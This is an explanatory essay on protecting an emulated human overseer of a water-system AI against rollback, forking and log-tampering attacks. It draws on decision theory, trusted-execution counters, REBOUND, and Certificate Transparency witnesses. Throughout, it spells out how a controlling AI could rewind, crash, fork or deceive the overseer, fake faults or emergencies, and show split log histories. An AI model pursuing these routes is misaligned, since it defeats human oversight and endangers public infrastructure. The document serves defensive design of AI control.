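He now reconsiders p for this junction and any later one. If he is at the first junction, he can expect 4p - 3p^2. If he is at the second, he can expect 4(1 - p) + p, which is 4 - 3p. Weighting these by 3/5 and 2/5 gives

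1.6 + 1.2p - 1.8p^2

This is highest when p is 1/3. The new plan seems worth 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the old one, so he wants to switch. But he has learned nothing, because he knew in the bar that he would reach a junction. And if he switched at every junction, he would average only 1 per trip instead of 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein show that continuing with probability 4/9 is the only plan he would not want to change when he reviews it this way. It earns about 1.19 per trip.

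Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. They argue that the driver controls only what he does at the junction in front of him, so he should treat his behaviour at the other junction as fixed. Exiting now is then worth 2/5 × 4, or 1.6. Continuing is worth an average of 2 if this is the first junction (home with probability 1/3, the motel with probability 2/3) and 1 if it is the second, which also comes to 1.6 overall. The choices are equally good, so he has no reason to abandon his plan.

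Piccione and Rubinstein had considered this approach themselves. In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they accept it as plausible but not as the only reasonable view. The driver will face identical circumstances at the next junction, so it is odd for him to assume that changing his mind here is no evidence of what he will do there. Another critic, Itzhak Gilboa, also removes the conflict in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, by treating the driver as two separate agents, but Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that anyone at a junction thinks of himself that way.

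The disagreement is mostly about why the driver should keep to his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to it "obviously the normative rule of behavior" in their first paper, and most of their critics also arrive at 2/3.

Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, are an exception. They argue that the driver learns from seeing an exit that he hasn't already left the highway. They conclude that he should continue with probability 0.53, and that any other choice exposes him to a set of bets on which he is sure to lose. A reader commenting on a forum post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver* derived the same number and pointed out that the calculation counts a trip twice if it passes both junctions, although each trip has only one payoff. With a probability of 0.53, the driver averages 1.28 per trip, so 2/3 is still better if he cares about how his trips end.

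### Counting awakenings

The driver's belief of 3/5 comes from counting junctions, and philosophers disagree about this kind of counting. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) made well known. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, again on Tuesday. After each waking they give her a drug that returns her beliefs to what they were before the experiment, much as a rewind would. When she wakes, she has to decide how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

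Elga argues that Beauty should assign heads a probability of one third. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to think Monday more likely than Tuesday, or the reverse. If she learned that it was Monday, heads and tails would be equally likely, because the researchers could just as well toss the coin that night. The three possible wakings are therefore equally likely, and only one of them happens if the coin lands heads.

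David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is one half. Beauty knew beforehand that she would wake at least once, so waking gives her no evidence about the coin. In *Sleeping beauty and self-location* (2006), Bostrom describes opinion as split between these two camps and argues that both are wrong.

The two methods can give the engineer very different answers. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the AI will put her through 10,000 sessions, and that otherwise it will ask her once. If she counts sessions as Elga counts wakings, the chance that she is in the middle of an attack is 91 percent. If she reasons like Lewis, it is still 0.1 percent.

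Bets show why both answers can seem right. Piccione and Rubinstein describe one that, in Beauty's case, wins her $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses her $1 if it landed tails. If she thinks the chance of heads is one half, she would accept it at every waking. She would then win $1.10 after heads but lose $2 after tails, an average loss of 45 cents. This seems to favour one third, but a defender of one half can reply that Beauty should foresee accepting twice after tails.

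*The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) makes a related point about a passenger who can't tell two junctions apart. The car exits at each junction with probability 1/2. Before the trip, the passenger should refuse to pay $30 for a ticket that wins $100 if the car passes both junctions, because the chance of winning is 1/4. At a junction he should buy one, because he now puts the chance at 1/3. The two decisions are consistent because a decision to buy at a junction applies at every junction he reaches, so he holds two tickets on every trip that wins.

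### Choosing the answer in advance

Beauty can avoid the losing bet without deciding between one half and one third. Before the experiment, she can work out that she would lose on average by accepting every time, and resolve to refuse. The forum post asks why the driver shouldn't do the same and remember or recalculate his original plan at each junction.

No source applies this to an emulated overseer, but the inference is fairly direct. Before her first session, the engineer can compare the total results of different rules for approving plans. For each rule, she can estimate how many good plans she would approve if the AI asked once, and how many bad ones she would approve if it asked 10,000 times. Neither number depends on which session she is in. She still has to estimate how likely an attack is and how many sessions it might involve, and she can be wrong about both when she chooses a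 rule.

She can also choose in advance without rejecting Elga's answer. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) discusses agents who count awakenings as Elga does and follow causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes. If the agent's other decisions are all made by exact copies, the best advance plan is always one that such an agent could follow without wanting to deviate.

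However, an agent who reasons this way can also settle on a worse rule. Tewolde and colleagues study rules that nobody could improve by changing a single decision while keeping the others fixed, and some of these are far from the best. For example, suppose the engineer expects to be careless in all the other sessions. She might reason that the AI will get a bad plan approved later anyway, so being strict now would achieve almost nothing and might block a good plan. She could reason like this in every session, and the AI would get its approval. By comparing whole rules in advance, she can see that being strict in every session would stop most bad plans.

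### What it costs to allow for 10,000 sessions

Suppose the water company accepts at most a 1 percent chance that a bad plan will ever be approved, and the AI might use up to 10,000 hidden sessions. Those sessions would take 20 hours at a thousand times human speed. The engineer's chance of wrongly approving a plan in any one session can then be at most about one in a million, by the formula for repeated approval.

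A simple model shows how an overseer's decisions get worse when she doesn't know how often she has been asked. In each session, she gets a score for how safe the plan looks, and she approves the plan if the score is above a threshold. Scores for bad plans follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for good plans have an average of 3 and the same spread. Every session produces a new, independent score.

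| Hidden sessions she allows for | Highest acceptable error rate per session | Threshold | Good plans approved in one session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 75% |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 24% |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 4.75 | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 5.61 | 0.5% |

If she allows for 10,000 hidden sessions, she refuses 24 out of 25 good plans, even if the AI is honest and asks only once. The exact share she refuses depends on how well she can tell good plans from bad. The earlier examples assumed that she approves 90 percent of good plans in a single session, which would require good plans to score about 3.6 on average. With that average, she would still approve 13 percent of them at the strictest standard for 10,000 sessions.

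She could also gather more evidence. If she could combine independent reviews of the same quality within one session, about 3.3 times as much evidence would let her again approve 75 percent of good plans with an error rate of one in a million. A two-hour session would become six and a half hours, or only about 23 seconds at a thousand times human speed. But a second look is rarely independent of the first. If she doesn't know that a certain valve can fail, she will miss the danger however long she studies the plan.

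Probably no one could confirm such a low error rate, either. To be 95 percent confident of it, the company would need to run about three million test sessions on bad plans without one wrong approval, which would take 250 days on one fast emulation. Even then, the tests would cover only the bad plans the testers had thought of.

### Three policies for the overseer

The engineer could always use the threshold of 4.75. This requires no outside help, but it penalises honesty. An AI that asks once with a good plan has a 4 percent chance of approval. If it secretly rewinds her and asks again, it will get approval after an average of 25 sessions, which take three minutes, so even an AI that proposed only good plans would have a reason to take control of her snapshots.

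The company could remove this advantage by letting the AI ask openly up to 10,000 times. In the model, nearly every good plan would then pass, and bad plans would still have only a 1 percent chance. But both results depend on the scores being independent. If she refuses a good plan because of the same misunderstanding every time, asking again won't help. If the AI learns from her refusals, a bad plan's chances could rise well above 1 percent.

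Alternatively, she could refuse every request that comes without outside proof of the session number. Piccione and Rubinstein rule out this kind of help by assuming that their driver cannot use any device to keep track of junctions. If he could mark his dashboard at the first junction, he would get home every time.

If the engineer had a reliable session number, she could be less strict in early sessions and stricter later. For example, she could allow herself a 0.5 percent chance of error in the first session and 0.25 percent in the second, then keep halving it each session. Her total chance of error would never exceed 1 percent, however often the AI asked. She would approve 66 percent of good plans in the first session and 58 percent in the second, but only about 10 percent in the tenth.

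The AI controls her network, though, so it can withhold the proof. This wouldn't get a bad plan approved, but it would stop her from approving anything. If a water main burst while the connection was down, she would have to refuse even an obviously necessary shutdown. The company would need an emergency procedure that worked without her, and an attacker could cut the connection to trigger it.

A third policy is to agree on different rules for different kinds of request before she starts work. She might judge a request to repaint a pump house by her ordinary standard, without proof of the session number, because a mistake would do little harm. She might always refuse plans that remove a manual override, so the AI would gain nothing by asking 10,000 times. For everything else, she might demand proof of the session number.

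But someone has to decide which kind of request each plan is. If the engineer decides, the AI can keep rewording a dangerous plan until she mistakes it for a routine one. The company could instead sort the requests using simple tests, such as whether a plan changes who can operate the pumps. But such tests are likely to miss unusual dangers, and catching those was part of the reason people wanted an overseer with human judgement.

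Finding the best set of rules may also be hard. Tewolde and colleagues note that finding the best plan for a forgetful agent is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast in every case. In their experiments, a leading commercial program that guarantees the best answer failed on all but tiny problems. This matters less for the engineer, because a company can choose sensible rules without proving they are the best.

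Agreed rules still seem the most practical of the three policies, as long as the company sorts the requests and serious ones require outside proof. The strict threshold could be a fallback for emergencies when no proof is available.

The engineer would also have to keep to the rules during a session. If she could make exceptions whenever she heard a good enough argument, the AI would have up to 10,000 chances to find one that persuaded her. A real emergency might justify an exception, but the AI controls what she sees and could fake an emergency. It would be safer for her to suggest rule changes and let the company make them through a channel the AI doesn't control.

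## Monotonic counters that show whether a state is current

The engineer's rules for serious requests depend on outside proof of how often the AI has asked. A monotonic counter, a stored number that can only go up, can help supply it. The counter can also stop the AI from running an old snapshot at all. Both uses need a program that checks the counter correctly, even though the program runs on the AI's machines.

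### Protected programs and unprotected storage

Trusted execution environments are meant for this situation. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017) describes how a processor with this feature gives a program an area of memory that no other software on the machine, including the operating system, can read or change. The program also gets a secret key, which is the same each time it runs on that processor but different if the program is modified or runs on another processor. The processor can also prove to outsiders which program is running, which is called remote attestation.

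If the engineer's emulation ran this way, the AI could not copy her mind while she was running, so it could return her only to states that her program had saved. But the AI could still stop and restart her, and the protected memory loses its contents when she stops, so her program would have to save her state on ordinary storage, which the AI controls. The program would encrypt and sign each state before saving it, but the same key would open Monday's file and Tuesday's, so a file that opened correctly could still be out of date.

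A running program can detect a swapped file by keeping a hash of its files in protected memory. Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues point out in *ROLLBACCINE* (2025) that an attacker can crash the program first, which wipes the hash. After the restart, the program can't distinguish the attack from an ordinary power cut.

Processors don't solve this problem by themselves. In *SGX enclaves*, a thread on Intel's forum, Sam5 asked whether SGX, Intel's early trusted execution environment, guarantees that saved data is current. An Intel employee replied that the processor does not do so directly, but that programs could use a monotonic counter in a separate component. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025) report in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* that most newer environments, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV, no longer come with a trusted counter. Users of these environments have to add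 a security chip, such as a trusted platform module (TPM), or rely on a counter service.

### Sealing a state

Burke and colleagues describe how a program uses a counter to seal its state. Suppose the engineer's nine o'clock snapshot carries the number 41, and the counter also stands at 41. After she refuses the pump plan at eleven, her program saves her again:

1. It hashes each part of her state, then combines those hashes into a single hash of the whole.
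2. It joins this hash to the next counter value, 42, and signs the result, which is called the seal.
3. It writes the encrypted state and the seal to ordinary storage.
4. It raises the counter to 42.

When the program loads a state, it checks the signature on the seal, compares the number in the seal with the counter, and recalculates the hash from the stored files. If the AI hands back the nine o'clock snapshot, the signature is valid and the hash matches, but the number in the seal is 41 and the counter is at 42, so the program doesn't run her. The AI can't change the number in the seal without invalidating the signature, and it can't lower the counter.

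The single hash matters because a human emulation might be spread over 20,000 processors, each saving its own share of the brain. If each share had only its own signature, the AI could combine Wednesday's copy of most shares with Monday's copy of a few. The AI could attempt this crude form of selective erasure without decrypting anything.

The AI might also try to replace the counter. *CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024) describes a system that protects the files of SGX programs. If its operator removes the stored state and starts again, the system creates a new counter. Users of a database would notice that their data had gone. But the AI could load the engineer's original starting snapshot with a new counter, and she would believe it was her first day. The water company would therefore need to know which counter belongs to her and reject verdicts that come with any other.

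### Crashes between saving and counting

A program can't save a state and raise the counter at the same instant, so a crash may happen between the two. If the program raises the counter to 42 and the power fails before it saves the state, the newest file will still be numbered 41. The program then won't load the engineer, even though nobody has attacked her. Brandenburger and colleagues note that the program may wrongly flag an honest server for a rollback.

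If the program saves first, a crash can leave a file numbered 42 while the counter is still at 41. A strict program will refuse this file too, and Hartono and colleagues acknowledge that a crash at this point prevents their system from restarting. A more tolerant program could accept a file one step ahead of the counter, but the AI could exploit this by crashing the engineer's program just before the counter goes up, restarting her from state 41 and letting the program save a different state 42. By repeating this, it could collect several files numbered 42 and pick the one in which she came closest to agreeing.

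*Ariadne* (Strackx and Piessens, 2016) presents a way to prevent this, which Burke and colleagues also use. After any crash, the recovery procedure raises the counter twice. A counter at 41 goes to 43, which makes every leftover file numbered 42 useless.

Parno, Lorch and colleagues present their earlier system, *Memoir* (2011), as the first to fully guarantee state continuity, meaning that a program always resumes from its latest state. Brandenburger and colleagues classify Memoir and Ariadne as variations of two-phase commit, in which a program prepares an operation before making it final, so that it can finish or repeat the operation after a crash. They add that this works only if repeating an operation always gives the same output.

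For the engineer, the operation would be the exact text of the AI's request. The method works only if her emulation is perfectly reproducible, because otherwise each crash gives the AI another attempt.

### Detecting a rollback and recovering from it

A counter can keep the AI from running an old version of the engineer, but it can't bring back the current version if the AI deletes it. Chu and colleagues distinguish rollback detection from rollback resistance. A program with rollback detection always notices a rollback and never runs on old data, though it may lose its data for good. If it has rollback resistance, it also recovers to a state it could have recovered to without the attack.

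A counter that only detects old states lets an attacker shut the program down. If the AI wanted to get rid of a strict overseer, it could delete her latest state. Her hardware would reject every older copy, so she couldn't be restarted.

Chu and colleagues built Rollbaccine to give unmodified programs rollback resistance. It copies every disk write to at least one other machine that also has a trusted execution environment. When a program needs to be sure that some data will survive a crash, Rollbaccine waits until the other machine has received that data. It copies everything else in the background. After a crash, it restores the disk from the machine with the latest data.

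Rollbaccine reduced speed by at most 19 percent in most tests, which used a database, a distributed file system and a web server workload. A simulated mail server, which constantly waits for data to reach the disk, lost 71 percent of its throughput. In a recovery test, checking a 600-gigabyte disk took about 395 seconds. At the same rate, checking one processor's share of a human emulation, 50 to 150 gigabytes, would take 33 to 100 seconds. If all 20,000 processors checked their shares at the same time, the engineer could be running again a few minutes after the machines restarted.

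Rollbaccine can recover only if enough copies survive. If an attacker controls all the machines, Rollbaccine can still detect the rollback but can't undo it. Chu and colleagues expect this to be rare because customers could take action against a cloud provider that rolled back their machines. The threat of such action might not deter an AI that wants control of a city's water, so at least one copy of the engineer should be on a machine that the AI can't reach.

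Rollback resistance also can't protect a program that checks a password before the new count of guesses is saved to disk. Chu and colleagues warn that an attacker could crash the program and guess again, as the repair-trade device did with the iPhone.

### How fast a counter can count

Hardware counters are slow, and many of them wear out. Hartono and colleagues compare four options, partly using earlier measurements from the ROTE project, in which several servers keep a count together. The third column shows how long each update would seem to an overseer running at 1,000 times human speed.

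| Counter | Time to raise it | Subjective time for the overseer | Number of updates possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Intel SGX | 80–250 ms | 80–250 seconds | About 1 million |
| TPM security chip | About 25 ms | About 25 seconds | 300,000 to 1.4 million |
| Protected block on a storage chip | About 20 ms | About 20 seconds | 4.3 billion |
| Four ROTE servers | 1–3 ms | 1–3 seconds | Unlimited |

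According to Brandenburger and colleagues, designers add some of this delay so that nobody can quickly run the counters up to their maximum. Even so, a program that raised an early SGX counter every 100 milliseconds would use it up in 29 hours.

A 100-millisecond update lasts 100 subjective seconds for the fast engineer, but her program could pause her until the update finishes. She wouldn't notice the pause because no time would pass in the simulation. If the program let her keep thinking instead, a crash during the update could erase up to 100 seconds of her thoughts.

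CRISP makes a similar trade-off. It can combine several saves into one counter update and let the program continue before the update is complete. An attacker can then roll back the most recent saves. Programs for which this risk is too high can call a function that waits until the counter is up to date.

The engineer's software could use such a function to hold back her verdict until the counter had caught up with the state in which she reached it. If the AI crashed her before then, it wouldn't know whether it was discarding a refusal or an approval. But holding back the verdict wouldn't be enough, because her questions during the two-hour session would usually show which way she was leaning.

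### Counting sessions instead of simulation steps

Raising the counter after every step of the simulation would make her sessions much slower. If each step covers 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, a two-hour session has 72 million steps. The session would otherwise take about seven seconds, but counting every step would take 83 days at 100 milliseconds per update. The four ROTE servers would need at least 20 hours. An early SGX counter would also run out after less than two minutes of her time.

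Counting sessions is much easier. If the program raised the counter once before she read the request and once when she gave her verdict, the two updates would add 0.2 seconds to each session. With two-hour sessions running continuously, an early SGX counter would last about 45 days, and the protected block on a storage chip would last nearly 500 years.

Saving the overseer's whole mind would probably take longer than incrementing the counter. If hashing each processor's share took 33 to 100 seconds, as in the recovery estimate, saving her before every session would take several times as long as the session itself. The program might instead save her once per subjective day and use a separate counter for the sessions in between.

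The AI could then crash her partway through a session and have her program load the state from that morning. The program would accept this state because it would still be the latest one saved. She would forget the session, along with everything else she had done since the morning.

The session counter should therefore work like the passcode chip's. It should go up at the start of every session and after every restart, before she receives any message. The count she signs would then include each interruption.

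Genuine faults would also raise the count, so the company would have to decide how many restarts to accept. If it allowed one per plan, an AI that used that restart whenever the engineer was about to refuse would raise a bad plan's chance of approval from 1 percent to about 2 percent. If faults interrupt one session in 1,000, independently of each other, two in a row would happen by chance only once in a million, so the company could reasonably investigate after the second.

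A faster counter would make it possible to restore the lost part of a session. Her program could record every message, with its exact arrival time in the simulation, and seal the record before passing the message on. After a crash, it would load the morning's state and replay the day's messages. If the emulation were exactly reproducible, she would reach the same point with the same objections. For a session with 200 messages, 2-millisecond counter updates would add 0.4 seconds, while 100-millisecond updates would add 20 seconds and nearly quadruple its length.

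No source proposes this for an emulation, but it is essentially what Memoir and Ariadne do with deterministic programs. It also fails if the AI can restore old contents in the protected memory itself, as attackers with physical access to a machine sometimes can.

### Machines that share the count

A group of machines can keep the count together, which avoids the wear and most of the delay. In *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017), several processors with trusted execution environments help each other detect rollbacks. An attacker can defeat the system only by resetting all the participating machines to their initial state.

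This gives little protection if the AI runs all the machines, so the water company could keep one in its own building and a regulator could keep another. The distance would slow updates. If a message took 10 milliseconds to reach the regulator and return, the engineer would experience each update as taking at least 10 seconds, which is still fast enough to count sessions.

*Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues, 2023) presents a similar service for programs in the cloud. It records a program's states in a ledger that the program can add to but not rewrite, and several protected machines confirm the latest entry. Burke and colleagues put its delay at about 30 to 40 milliseconds per update.

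Chu and colleagues criticise Nimble for the work it requires. Adapting one large file system to it took three person-months. To keep that file system fast, the Nimble team updated the ledger only once every 100 writes, which leaves recent writes unprotected. When Chu and colleagues made the Nimble version update the ledger after every write, their own system was 208 times faster than it.

That comparison used a file system under constant load. An overseer who needs two updates every seven seconds could easily wait 40 milliseconds for each. Nimble also signs its entries in a way that outsiders can verify, which slows it down but would be useful to the water company.

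Shared counters would also make it easier to move the engineer to new hardware. A counter inside one machine stays there, but an emulation that uses 20,000 processors will regularly need replacements for broken ones. The old copy could, however, keep running after the move. Chu and colleagues describe an attacker who pretends that a machine has crashed, waits for the user to start a replacement, and then runs both. Rollbaccine gives each restarted machine a new identity and excludes the old one from the group. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (Vasileaidis, Schunter and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for moving protected programs. The system checks each program and its state on arrival and limits the program to one registered instance.

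### Clients who remember together

The AI could also make a fork, which is two or more copies of one state that run separately and don't know about each other. It could connect the water company to one copy of the engineer and the grid operator to another. Each copy would remember everything its own client had told it, so neither client would notice anything odd.

Brandenburger and colleagues' protocol, Lightweight Collective Memory, detects this without a counter. Each client stores a small, fixed amount of data about its dealings with the server, which lets the clients and the protected program check that they agree about the past. An attacker can still separate two clients, but must then keep them separated forever to avoid detection. If the engineer who has been talking to the water company ever answers the grid operator, somebody will notice that the histories don't match.

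Each client can also see through the protocol which of its requests are stable, meaning enough other clients have since used the same copy of the program. If the grid operator's requests stopped becoming stable, the operator could call the water company and compare records. In tests on a simple database already running in SGX, the protocol reduced throughput by 2 to 28 percent.

However, it assumes that all clients are honest, and in the engineer's case the AI is one of them. Suppose neither company contacts her between nine and eleven on Monday. If she refuses during that time and the AI rewinds her to nine, no honest client remembers anything that she has forgotten. The companies could make this harder by opening every session themselves, but the AI could still rewind her to just after the opening. The protocol is therefore most useful for detecting forks and long rewinds, and the company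 would still need a counter for the sessions.

### Restoring an overseer with permission

Sometimes the water company will want to restore an older version of the engineer, for example because a faulty update has made her confused. The earlier counter systems don't allow this, because they treat every rollback as an attack. Burke and colleagues designed REBOUND for software companies, which often have to return to an earlier release when a new one fails.

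Suppose the engineer is in state 57 and the company wants to return her to state 50, from before the update. REBOUND gives this job to a reference monitor, a small trusted program that runs separately from the software it protects:

1. The monitor records who asked for the restore, which state they want and why.
2. It checks that they have permission and that nobody has barred state 50 from use.
3. It checks the stored copy of state 50 against the current sealed records.
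4. It creates state 58, which has the same contents as state 50 and a note of where they came from.
5. It records that the restore is complete, seals the new records with the number 58, saves them and raises the counter.

The counter only goes up, and the original seal on state 50 remains out of date. The engineer forgets everything between states 50 and 57, but the record of those states survives. Her program could show her the record when she wakes, so she would know which sessions she had lost without trusting the AI's account.

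The company can also bar a state permanently by having the monitor add an entry that marks the state as unusable. For example, the company might bar every state from the hours before a serious refusal, so that nobody could erase the refusal by restoring one of them.

The records have to be as current as the state. Burke and colleagues describe a "second-order rollback attack", in which the attacker deceives the person who chooses what to restore. Suppose the company decides to load the engineer's latest backup from before the faulty update, which dates from Wednesday. It asks the storage system for a list of backups, and the AI sends one from Monday morning with its genuine old seal. The nine o'clock snapshot appears to be the latest backup, so the company approves a restore that erases her refusal of the pump plan. An old list might also omit the entries that bar certain states.

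REBOUND prevents this by combining its list of versions, its list of snapshots and its log into one hash, which it seals with the current counter value. Monday's list doesn't match the current hash, so the monitor rejects it.

Burke and colleagues also argue that a program should not log its own restores. Auditing standards require independent evidence, and a faulty or malicious program could omit, reorder or falsify entries. If the AI's management software kept the log, it could record a rewind as routine maintenance. In REBOUND, the monitor that performs a restore also logs it and seals the log entry together with the new state.

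REBOUND caused only small delays in tests with software releases. A build that normally took 220 seconds took about 230, and restoring an earlier release took less than a second longer than the usual 20 seconds. Recording a new state took 0.4 seconds at first and up to about a second after 100 releases, much longer than Nimble's 30 to 40 milliseconds. Burke and colleagues attribute this partly to a software library that limits how often the system can seal. A one-second pause would be nearly 17 minutes of the engineer's time, but she would not experience it. The delay would be acceptable if her program saved her only once per subjective day.

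The monitor can show that somebody asked for a restore, but not whether the stated reason was true. If the AI had permission to restore the engineer after hardware faults, it could falsely report a fault every time she refused. The log would show a suspicious series of restores, but that would help only if someone read it before acting on her approval. Burke and colleagues suggest requiring several people to approve destructive commands, but they leave the choice of such rules to others.

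*Trust Management as a Service* (Gregor, Ozga and colleagues, 2020) describes a system with rules of this kind. One of its first users was a company that wanted to limit how many machine learning models a customer could produce with its software, a limit the customer might have exceeded by using rollbacks. The system lets a board of stakeholders approve changes to its security policies. If at most f members might be dishonest or careless, a change needs at least f + 1 approvals, so that at least one reliable member must have agreed. Some members can also have a veto.

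For the engineer, the board might consist of the water company, a regulator and someone who represents her interests. If at most one of them could be deceived or corrupted, any restore would need two approvals. The AI could report a fault and request a restore, but it would have no vote. The members should also inspect the fault themselves, because an error in the AI's description would mislead all of them if they relied on it.

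## Append-only logs and outside witnesses

A counter can show the water company that the engineer has had 41 sessions, but not what the AI asked or what she answered. To check that, the company needs a record that the AI can add to but can't rewrite. Web browsers already rely on a system of such records called Certificate Transparency to expose false website certificates.

### The DigiNotar breach

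A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular website. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates, and a browser generally accepts one for any website from any authority on its list. Somebody who breaks into one authority can therefore impersonate nearly any site.

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar and created 531 false certificates for 344 domain names, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found that attackers had used a certificate for google.com for weeks to intercept connections between Google and about 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran.

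DigiNotar revoked some of the certificates but kept the breach secret. Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011) says the news came out when someone in Iran tried to log in to Gmail, got a warning about the certificate and posted about it on a forum. DShield's *DigiNotar audit* reports that parts of the logs on some of DigiNotar's servers were gone, so the company couldn't say what it had issued. It went bankrupt that September.

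DigiNotar kept its logs on machines the intruder controlled. A diary of the engineer's sessions would have the same weakness if it were kept on the AI's machines.

The breach gave urgency to Certificate Transparency, which keeps a record of certificates outside the authorities that issue them. Authorities send their new certificates to public logs. A log returns a signed timestamp as a promise to include the certificate, and browsers can reject certificates that come without one. Website owners can then search the logs for certificates they never asked for. Under this system, DigiNotar's intruder would have had to publish the google.com certificate in a log, where Google could have found it, or have browsers reject it.

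Laurie, Messeri and Stradling point out in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that the logs make it possible to notice a false certificate but don't prevent anyone from issuing one. The website's owner then has to get it revoked. The same method could record other data, including an overseer's verdicts.

### Hash trees

Checking a log would be slow if everyone had to download all of it. Certificate Transparency avoids this with a Merkle tree, which condenses the whole list into a single hash. Suppose a log of the engineer's sessions has four entries:

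- A: the AI opens a session
- B: she refuses
- C: the AI opens another session
- D: she approves

The log's operator builds the tree from the bottom up:

1. Hash each entry separately, which gives a, b, c and d.
2. Hash a and b together to get ab, and c and d together to get cd.
3. Hash ab and cd together to get the root.

The operator then signs the root and the number of entries. This signed summary is a checkpoint.

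To prove that the refusal B is in the log, the operator supplies an inclusion proof consisting of only a and cd. The water company hashes B itself to get b, combines b with a to get ab, and combines ab with cd. If the result matches the root in the checkpoint, B is in the log. The proof takes two hashes for four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. At the usual 32 bytes per hash, the proof is 640 bytes.

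A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one. Suppose the company saved the root when the log had only the entries A, B and C. That root is the hash of ab and c. The operator now supplies ab, c and d. The company combines ab with c and compares the result with the saved root. It then combines c with d, combines the result with ab, and compares that with the new root. If the AI had changed the refusal B into an approval, ab would be different and one of these comparisons would fail. For a million entries, a consistency proof takes at most 21 hashes.

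### Two histories at once

These proofs don't stop an operator from keeping two logs and showing them to different people, which is called a split view. Suppose the AI runs the log. It could show the water company a version in which the engineer approved the pump plan in her first session, and show a regulator one that records her refusal. Entries are only added to each version, so both pass every consistency check. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a split view defeats the checks in their protocol, so users have to trust each log's operator.

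The company and the regulator could discover the split by comparing their checkpoints, a practice engineers call gossip. An overview by A-SIT, an Austrian centre for IT security, also lists anonymous requests, blockchains and witnesses as defences. Gossip works only if people remember to compare checkpoints and have a connection that the AI can't filter.

A witness is an outside party that signs a log's checkpoints and never signs two that conflict. *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a specification that several projects follow, describes the exchange. *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* requires these steps:

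1. The log sends its new checkpoint, the size of the last checkpoint that the witness signed, and a consistency proof between the two.
2. The witness checks the log's signature, compares the old size with its own notes and checks the proof. If the log hasn't grown, the root must be the same as before.
3. The witness saves the new checkpoint and only then returns its signature, with the time.

A witness needs to store only one checkpoint for each log. It doesn't read the entries, so it would sign a log full of false statements as long as nobody had rewritten it. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* leaves checking the contents to separate monitors, who know what the entries should contain.

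A single witness could be dishonest, so the company might appoint ten and accept a checkpoint only with seven signatures. Two conflicting histories would need 14 signatures in total, so at least four of the ten witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. Four dishonest witnesses are enough to get both histories accepted if the AI shows one history to three of the honest witnesses and the other to the remaining three.

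| Signatures required out of 10 | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

A stricter rule makes a split harder but the log easier to block. If the company required all ten signatures, a single broken witness would stop every serious request.

### Witness networks in 2025 and 2026

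The software for witnesses exists, but few independent organisations run it reliably yet. Google's TrustFabric team built a small dedicated device, the ArmoredWitness, and placed 15 of them with custodians around the world. However, transparency.dev treats all 15 as a single party for purposes of trust, because the same team is responsible for them. Google also lists witnesses that it operates itself for development and staging, with a production witness still in preparation.

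*Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes the first ready-made policy for production use of Sigsum, a free project for logging signatures. The policy relies on two logs and three witnesses. Three companies run the witnesses, but all three have the same parent company, which Rudberg acknowledges as a weakness. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes another public witness. It keeps its keys in ordinary software, and its monitoring doesn't page anyone if it fails.

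Sigstore, a service for signing open-source software, announced a new version of its log in October 2025. Its *Rekor v2 GA* promised witnesses "soon", and its *Releases* shows that the developers enabled them in the software that November. The new log takes a few seconds to respond because it handles entries in batches, but Sigstore considers the stronger guarantees worth the delay.

Website certificates may bring the largest change. Today an authority signs a certificate and then logs it. With Merkle Tree Certificates, it would log the certificate first and then sign a checkpoint that covers it, and the browser would receive an inclusion proof. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) explains that nobody could then issue a certificate without putting it in a public tree. The main motive is to save bandwidth, because signatures that resist quantum computers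 are large.

These certificates also need signatures from outside the authority. *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like* (DeBlasio, 2026) says that Chrome plans to require one signature from the authority and one from a mirror, a full copy of the log that a different organisation runs. DeBlasio stresses that the details aren't final. *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Apple has chosen to require three signatures. Google plans to start with a group of experienced log operators in early 2027. Cloudflare's *Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) announces an authority that will issue such certificates at scale.

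A water company that wanted ten independent witnesses today would probably have to recruit some of them itself. Banks, universities or other utilities could serve, since a witness stores little data and doesn't need to know how a water system works.

### A session record for the engineer

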